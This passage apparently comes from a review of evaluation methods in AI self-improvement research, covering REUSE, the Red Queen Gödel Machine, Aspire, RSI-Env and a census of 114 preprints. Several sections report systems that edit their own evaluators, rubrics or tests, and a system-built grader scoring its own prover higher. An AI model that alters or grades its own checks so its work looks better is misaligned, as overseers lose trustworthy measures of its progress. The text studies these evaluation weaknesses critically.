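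The guarantee also assumes that the test tasks are independent of everything that shaped the search. A public benchmark may violate this assumption, because the model that proposes the changes could have seen the tasks during training.

REUSE guarantees an improvement only on the distribution from which the tests were drawn. If 70% of that distribution is bug fixing, the change that harms code review counts as an improvement, and with enough tasks REUSE will accept it. For the guarantee to apply to the intended use, developers would first have to draw the tests in the proportions of that use. REUSE also doesn't correct a faulty grader, since it relies on the passes the grader gives. Sun and colleagues leave the control of other measures, such as safety and cost, to future work.

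### Evaluators that change with the agents

A fixed test stops being useful once every good candidate scores about the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator improve along with the agents. Its name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system adds editable evaluators to the task agents and meta agent of Hyperagents, and uses the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

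The search runs in periods, and the current evaluator stays fixed during each one so that its scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a reference set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already marked. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. The estimate is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the true accuracy, so an evaluator that was right 9 times out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one right 80 times out of 100 gets about 0.73.

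After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the others, such as results from running code. Agents get new scores when the search returns to them. Without the deletion, old scores can outweigh those from the new evaluator. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents stayed almost the same after a replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90. The periods between replacements become longer as the search goes on, which limits the amount of regrading.

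For coding, the researchers added a reviewer that judges each fix and kept the usual tests as part of the score. The comparison system used the same kind of search with fixed evaluators. On held-out DeepSWE tasks, the agent developed with the reviewer solved 82.1%, against 75.0% for the comparison. These percentages would fit a test set of only 28 tasks, where the difference would be two tasks, but the agent also led when both used more reasoning. On Polyglot, it solved 71.7% against 69.9%, with less computing. Adding a reviewer changes the suite's composition because the score now includes a quality that the tests miss. The held-out results show that this helped the agent pass tests, but not whether its code became easier to maintain, which is one reason to use a reviewer.

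The gain in writing scientific papers was larger. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the system's best writer and 21.8% from the comparison writer. At about the same search cost as the comparison writer, the system's writer reached 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, but without it the averages are still about 44% and 26%. It is less clear that the papers were better, because no human reviewed them and the AI reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%.

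The result for mathematical proofs is weaker. The system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 across three AI graders, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built prover. One of the three was the system's own grader, and without it the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. These averages imply that the system's grader gave its own prover about 4.9 and the hand-built one about 4.1. It was also the most accurate grader on proofs with human marks, so its higher score may reflect real merit that the other two missed. But it had also guided the search, so its marks are not an independent check. The hand-built prover also produced more proofs that earned full marks, 55.0% against 48.3%.

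Changing the evaluator can correct a known grader error. The comparison system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind and judged about 80% of the reference papers correctly. However, equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

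In a robotics experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. Agents designed rewards for training a four-legged robot to walk, and after the first period the researchers added an obstacle that grew over time. The average score on a held-out jumping task was 0.365 with the obstacle, compared with 0.306 with fixed walking tasks. All five runs with the obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without it. This comes closest to correcting the task mix, but the researchers chose the obstacle, and learning to step over things presumably helps with jumping.

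The reference set keeps the evaluators from drifting, but it also has its own mix of papers. If those papers all came from one field, an evaluator could keep getting better at judging that field and still be bad at judging others. In an article about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues accept that the reference set ties the evaluation to "whatever that ground truth can already measure." They hope to add richer goals and keep the reference set only as a safeguard.

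### Goals without tests

Developers could also hide the tests and just describe what they want. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aspire*, gave agents general goals like those people set themselves, such as becoming a better physicist. The agents had to choose their own data, training methods and tests, and could change either a model's weights or a harness. The researchers then tested the resulting systems on 520 hidden items written by experts for six goals.

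The agents could run the whole process, but they rarely improved model weights, and those improvements were unstable. The best evolved harness scored below the human-built Qwen-Agent. Agents often trained on unsuitable data and trusted their own narrow tests, so their gains did not carry over to the hidden test items. Further training sometimes erased earlier progress. Hiding the tests did not remove composition error, because the agents had to create their own test suite and chose a poor mix of tasks.

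*RSI-Env* (2026) compares described goals with benchmark feedback more directly, using an agent that improves itself:

| What guided the agent | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, solved in at least one of three attempts | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| A goal of general improvement | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| A goal naming the relevant ability | 53.3% | 14.6% | 88.0% |
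| Benchmark feedback | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

(The third row comes from three separate runs, with goals of better reasoning, better agent skills and more knowledge.)

Benchmark feedback produced the best results in mathematics and command-line work, but accuracy on the factual questions in SimpleQA fell by 16.4 points. The gains are small, since 6.7 points on the AIME is about two questions, while the SimpleQA loss is much harder to attribute to chance. Describing the goal did not prevent trade-offs either. The run directed at knowledge ended at 53.0% on the science test GPQA, while the run directed at reasoning reached 69.2%.

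### What self-improvement studies check

Most of these remedies are new, and the census by Chen and colleagues suggests that even simpler precautions are far from universal. They searched for preprints that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant and found 114 that report running a loop and evaluating the result. In 90 of these, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

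Sixty percent of the studies report a test on tasks that weren't used for selection. Of the other 36 studies, 14 also used their test tasks to choose among versions, for example by reporting the best-scoring one. Five kept separate tasks for only part of the main result, eight don't explain how the tests relate to the improvement loop, and nine report no test beyond the development tasks. Only 17 studies used an acceptance rule that allows for noise. In 14 studies, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those report no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

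In the census, 27 of the 90 studies (30%) claimed to cover more than they tested. For example, a study might describe open-ended self-improvement but test only programming. The census does not measure whether each suite matches its intended use.

Both figures are probably too favourable. An AI assistant proposed the codes for every study, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30. A third reader, who didn't know which codes were whose, sided with the person in 174 of their 177 disagreements. In the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, only 45% tested on tasks unused for selection, and 55% claimed more than they tested. Across all eligible studies, the rate of overclaiming was 55% in the human-coded sample and 19% in the rest. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.
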